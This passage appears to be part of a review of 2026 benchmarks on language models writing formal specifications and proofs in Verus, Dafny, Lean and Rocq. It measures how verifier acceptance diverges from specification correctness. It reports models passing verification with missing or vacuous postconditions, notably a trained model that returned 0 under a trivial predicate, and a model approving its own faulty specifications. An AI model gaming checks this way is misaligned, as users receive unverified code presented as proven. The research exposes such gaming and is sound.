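All these problems are small, while real software consists of many functions that depend on each other. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on combinations of small problems that they can already solve. For the proof tests, the researchers chained verified Rust functions from VerusBench, so that each function's output became the next one's input. They kept the code and the statement of what each function should do, but removed the proofs and the formal postconditions. The model had to restore both so that Verus accepted the whole program.

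If each function's proof succeeded or failed independently, a model that proves 94% of single functions would prove 0.94², or about 88%, of the pairs. The table compares this prediction with the results for 100 chains of each length.

| Functions in the chain | GPT-5.6-Sol | Predicted | Kimi-K3 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | – | 87.9% | – |
| 2 | 69.0% | 88% | 69.6% | 77% |
| 3 | 35.0% | 83% | 57.9% | 68% |
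| 10 | 0% | 54% | 0% | 28% |

Both models did worse than predicted. GPT-5.6-Sol was ahead on single functions, but Kimi-K3 solved far more chains of three, so anyone using single-function results to choose a model for the longer programs would have chosen the wrong one.

Joining functions adds work partly because Verus relies on the called function's postcondition, not its code, when it checks a call. Suppose one function returns a list, and the next adds up the elements but requires at most 100 of them so that the sum can't overflow. The first function's postcondition then has to guarantee that the list has at most 100 elements, even if nothing in that function's own task requires it. In chains of three functions, 70% of GPT-5.6-Sol's verification failures included errors both in the part that connects the functions and elsewhere in the program.

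The limit of ten repair rounds may also have contributed. GPT-5.6-Sol used all ten in every verification failure on chains of two and three, and a longer chain needs more proof within the same limit. Agents that could run Verus freely did very well on the tasks from real systems in VeruSAGE-Bench, although each task required a proof of only one function. The zero for chains of ten might therefore rise with more rounds, but Fang and colleagues did not test this.

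At that length, Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs, but none counted because they all left out required parts of the specification. Verus had verified only a simplified fragment of each chain.

The chains are artificial, since their functions have only matching types in common. They test only proof, because the model never has to interpret a description or write code. Even so, two models that could prove about 90% of the single functions could not prove any chain of ten.

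## What verifier acceptance says about the specification

In CodeWalk, Verus accepted 19 programs of ten functions each, although every program left out required parts of the specification. Several studies from 2026 measure how often a verifier accepts a program whose specification is incomplete or wrong.

### Accepted specifications against a reference

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,716 Verus files that five language models had produced inside four existing systems. Each file combines a Rust function with a specification and a proof, and each of the 762 tasks has a reference specification. Verus accepted just over half of the files. The study compared 7,081 of the accepted files with 1,774 that compiled but failed at the proof.

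Call the model's precondition and postcondition P and Q, and those of the reference P₀ and Q₀. To compare the two specifications, Verus tries to prove four implications:

- P₀ ⇒ P: the model's precondition allows every input that the reference allows.
- Q ⇒ Q₀: the model's postcondition rules out every output that the reference rules out.
- P ⇒ P₀: the model's precondition allows no additional inputs.
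- Q₀ ⇒ Q: the model's postcondition rules out no additional outputs.

A specification that satisfies P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀ is at least as strong as the reference, which the study calls soundness. One that satisfies P ⇒ P₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q is no stronger than the reference, which the study calls completeness. If all four implications hold, the two specifications are equivalent. PostcondBench, which found far more correct postconditions than complete ones, uses "complete" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that a postcondition detects every broken program.

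One function returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. The model's postcondition requires the result to have the minimum length, but not to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], this postcondition accepts [9]. Here Q ⇒ Q₀ fails and the other three implications hold.

| Measure | Accepted files | Files that failed at the proof | Rank correlation with acceptance |
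|---|---|---|---|
| Proved at least as strong as the reference | 69.4% | 37.9% | 0.261 |
| Proved no stronger than the reference | 55.2% | 22.0% | 0.266 |
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 46.8% | 14.5% | 0.263 |
| Average share of correct test outputs accepted | 90.7% | 77.7% | 0.194 |
| Average share of wrong test outputs rejected | 95.8% | 81.0% | 0.239 |

An accepted file is about three times as likely as a failed one to have a specification equivalent to the reference. Acceptance is therefore evidence of equivalence, but the correlation is modest, at 0.26. Part of the correlation may arise because simple functions are easier both to specify and to verify.

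The 46.8% is a lower bound, because Verus can fail to prove a true implication. The comparison of postconditions also covers inputs that the precondition excludes. In one case, a specification for the minimum of an array failed only because the comparison did not assume that the array was non-empty.

Wang and colleagues therefore added tests and a check for trivial conditions. About 42% of the accepted files passed everything, including the four implications. In about 24%, they found firm evidence of a problem, either a concrete counterexample or a proof that a condition was trivial. Most of the remaining third failed only the implications, so their specifications may or may not be faulty.

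Acceptance is a worse guide to specification quality when comparing whole systems. With the same surrounding system, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner's files than for Llama's, but the two models' specifications showed no clear difference in strength or equivalence. Two other systems, both using the same model, differed by 20.6 points in acceptance but by at most 0.5 points on the three reference measures.

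### Missing and empty postconditions

A program can also pass verification without any postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) distinguish three questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program's postcondition refers to the separate specification, and whether that specification captures what the user wanted.

One study reproduced an existing pipeline that writes Python programs via Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7, and inspected the programs that Dafny accepted.

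| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The pipeline's prompt may explain this, although the experiment did not separate the prompt's effect from that of the model or the rest of the pipeline. The example in the prompt has a method without a postcondition and a list of expected results for particular inputs. Dafny checks those results when the program runs, but assumes them during verification. It still proves that the method terminates and performs no illegal operations, but nothing general about the method's output.

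The most informative figure is the 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs that had no postcondition. The 1.9% is less informative because, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, the check behind it rejects some good specifications. For example, a method that doubles a number would fail the check if it stated directly that the result equals 2x instead of using a separately defined condition. Most of the code was right, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs added little evidence of that.

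Even a postcondition that refers to the specification can be empty. The paper illustrates this with a method that should return the largest number in a list. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 instead of 7. Dafny accepts the method because MaxCorrect, despite its name, requires only that the result be at least 0. This example is invented, but the model that Tan trained did the same thing when it returned 0 for the cowbell puzzle.

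Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed hidden tests. On a set of simpler Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 verified programs (11.5%) failed. A weak specification, a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust, or a wrong test could have caused these failures.

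The programs that passed the tests give clearer evidence about specifications. Of the 1,316 on VeriContest, only 535 (41%) had a specification that met the suite's own standard. Most of the other 781 therefore had a specification that did not match the task, which testing the code alone would have missed.

### Running a specification as code

VerusEval's comparisons depend on reference specifications, which take a lot of work to write and may be wrong. *Verus-SpecGym*, by Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), avoids them by running the model's specification on test cases. Its 581 tasks come from the programming-contest website Codeforces. The model writes a precondition and a postcondition, with no program to verify.

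The paper's introductory example is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or to return −1 if the number is absent. Four faulty specifications show why the suite needs four kinds of test:

- A precondition that requires each element to be larger than the one before rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].
- A precondition that checks only the list's length accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3].
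- A postcondition that requires a position in the list rejects the correct answer −1 when the number is absent.
- A postcondition that accepts any position of the number allows 3 as the answer for 20 in the first list, where the leftmost position is 1.

Verus specifications are logical formulas and do not normally run. Agarwal and colleagues first use Verus to try to prove that a specification accepts or rejects a test case. If that is inconclusive, they compile the specification into Rust and run it. Many of the tests come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. If a hack succeeded, the postcondition must reject the broken program's wrong output.

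Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 51.1%, while three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Many of the open-weight models' failures were compilation errors, so their scores partly measure knowledge of Verus. If the tests had not included cases that a specification must reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%.

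GPT-5.3-Codex could often write a correct program for a problem even when its specification was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that the model had specified incorrectly, each with a single correct answer per input. It solved 153 of them (82%) in Python.

GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 (26%) that compiled but failed a test. This is a reason to be cautious about the self-judged matches in VerifyThisBench, although that benchmark used different models and tasks. The experiment covers only one model judging itself, so a different judge might miss fewer errors.

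Gemini scored 77.8% in Verus-SpecGym but only 22.6% for specifications in VeriContest. In Verus-SpecGym, it worked as an agent with Verus, three sample tests and up to 75 minutes per task, while VeriContest allowed one attempt and compared the result with a reference. The two suites also use different problems. Still, the gap suggests that one-shot scores greatly understate how well a model can specify a problem when it can check its work.

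Tests can also miss errors in a specification, and VerusEval gives an idea of how often. Of the 4,749 accepted files that passed every available test, Verus could prove 63% equivalent to the reference. To find out what tests miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 altered specifications, each with a known change, and their tests detected 82% of them. One undetected change removed the requirement that a length N be positive. An input with N = 0 would have revealed the change if it met every other requirement, but every invalid input in the suite also broke another requirement, so the altered specification still rejected them all.

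The tests caught none of the 72 postconditions that had become stricter. The unchanged program met these conditions, so its correct outputs could not violate them. A stricter postcondition may be harmless for that program but wrongly exclude other correct programs.

### Better specifications or a stronger prover

When a specification fails a check that requires a proof, either the specification or the prover may be at fault. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart with a method called Coins. VeruSAGE-Bench comes from a different team.

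Coins puts the input and output of a test case into a Rocq specification, and a model has to prove that the specification accepts them. A specification passes this stage only if proofs succeed for all its correct test cases, which average 756 per problem. Coins then looks for wrong outputs that the specification provably accepts. Experts wrote and cross-checked baseline specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems.

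In the main experiment, six models first proved that their own specifications accept the correct cases. The team then replaced either the specifications or the prover. These averages come from each model's published scores.

| Specification | Prover | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | The same model | 7.8% |
| Written by experts | The same model | 12.9% |
| The model's own | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.9% |

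Human specifications thus added 5.08 percentage points, and the stronger prover added 3.05. Gemini is also one of the six models, so switching to it as the prover could not change Gemini's own result. Without Gemini, the gains would be about 5.6 and 3.7 points, so specifications still matter more.

The larger gain comes partly from human specifications being valid Rocq, as well as free of mistakes in meaning. Many of the models' specifications were not valid Rocq, including 36 of Gemini's 164 and 151 of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Yang and colleagues name syntax as the main obstacle and found that specifications that passed all the correct cases also rejected the wrong ones.

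The prover also limits what Coins can measure. Gemini could prove all the correct cases for only 50 of the 164 problems (30.5%) with the human specifications, and for 46 (28.0%) with its own. Most of the other 114 human specifications are presumably right even though Gemini could not prove all their correct cases, so the similar results do not show that Gemini specifies programs almost as well as the experts. Verus-SpecGym avoids much of this uncertainty by running specifications as code.

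### Faults in the reference specifications

Several of these comparisons treat a human-written reference as correct. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 16 of 189 references in VERINA. Twelve had postconditions that were too weak, and four had incorrect ones. VERINA's developers have since addressed 15 of the 16.

Random testing found most of the faults. For each test case, it checks that the precondition allows the input, that the postcondition accepts the expected output, and that the postcondition accepts no other output. The last check assumes that the task has only one right answer. This check works well on conditions such as "if the result is true, the list is a rotation of a sorted list". A program that always returns false satisfies this condition, and the check finds the problem by trying false as the output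 for a sorted list. On VERINA, nine minutes of testing found 13 faults. A Lean prover found the remaining three in about eight hours by comparing the references with newly generated specifications.

The generated specifications had fewer faults than the human-written ones. Feng and colleagues classified three of their system's 188 specifications as incorrect and two as too strict. However, this count relies partly on their own judgement of the differences between the two versions, and they could have missed an error common to both.

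On CLEVER, the same tests found 18 faulty tasks out of 161, while Sosso and colleagues later found arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications. Random tests are therefore an easy first check but can miss most of the faults. In 48 of the 80 cases, the error was a slip in writing the Lean formula. The most common slip was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "the list is non-empty and the result is its maximum" is impossible to satisfy when the list is empty.

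Impossible specifications can also produce false matches. In CLEVER, two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either one, they count as equivalent whatever they require. Two of the equivalences that Claude proved were vacuous in this way.

Translating specifications between languages adds more faults. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their translated specifications and found a handful of trivially solvable tasks. Some had lost conditions in translation, and others came from incomplete human specifications. Their full collection includes tasks known to be faulty, for research on repair, but they tested models only on the 10,868 tasks that passed their quality checks.

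A post in the forum thread *A benchmark for SPARK proof work* describes similar problems in tasks translated into SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada programming language. Four postconditions contradicted themselves, so no program could satisfy them. Another task was unprovable because of code at the top of the file that the model was not allowed to edit. Both problems had looked like model failures in the scores.

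The post also reports a task on cumulative products that eight of nine models solved in Dafny and none solved in Lean or Verus. It attributes the difference to Dafny's unbounded integers, which make it unnecessary to prove that nothing overflows. This is plausible for Verus, but Lean's ordinary integers are also unbounded, so something else probably made the Lean version hard.

The post's remedy is to publish each task with a proof that some program can satisfy it. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, instead lets an agent submit a proof that the task is faulty. The agent can show that the reference program breaks the specifications, that no program can satisfy one of them, or that they contradict each other. A task with such a defect then doesn't count against the agent.

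Neither remedy catches a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy. The models' answers exposed one in VerusEval, where the reference for finding the minimum of an array did not require the result to be an element of the array. All 11 accepted answers, from five models, included this requirement, so they were stronger than the reference, not equivalent to it. After Wang and colleagues corrected the reference, 10 of the 11 answers were equivalent to it. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious references in total and found probable defects in 36, most often a missing guarantee. They did not review the other 701 references, which had triggered none of their warning signs, so the overall defect rate is unknown.

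### Does a fixed specification avoid the problem?

Most component tasks do not let the model choose the specification. For the loop with lo, hi and mid, a model cannot replace the goal lo = hi with "true", so an accepted invariant proves exactly what the task requires. This is a good defense of component tasks against the results on missing and empty postconditions, which concern specifications that models wrote.

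A fixed specification does not help if it is wrong. In CLEVER, the Claude agent proved that 104 of its programs met their reference specifications, but 34 of those specifications were faulty. For the GPT-5.4 agent, 33 of 105 were faulty. Attempts to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the faulty specifications, because a program can often satisfy a specification that is too weak.

The 34 proofs are genuine, so they are still evidence that the agent can write code and prove that it meets a given specification, although a weak specification may have made the work easier. They don't show whether the programs do what their English descriptions ask. An impossible specification makes a capable prover look worse, unless the benchmark gives credit for showing that the task is impossible.

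Acceptance is also more informative when the specification has passed independent checks. Testing the specification on a few correct and incorrect outputs takes little effort and would reveal the flaw in MaxCorrect, which accepts 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7].
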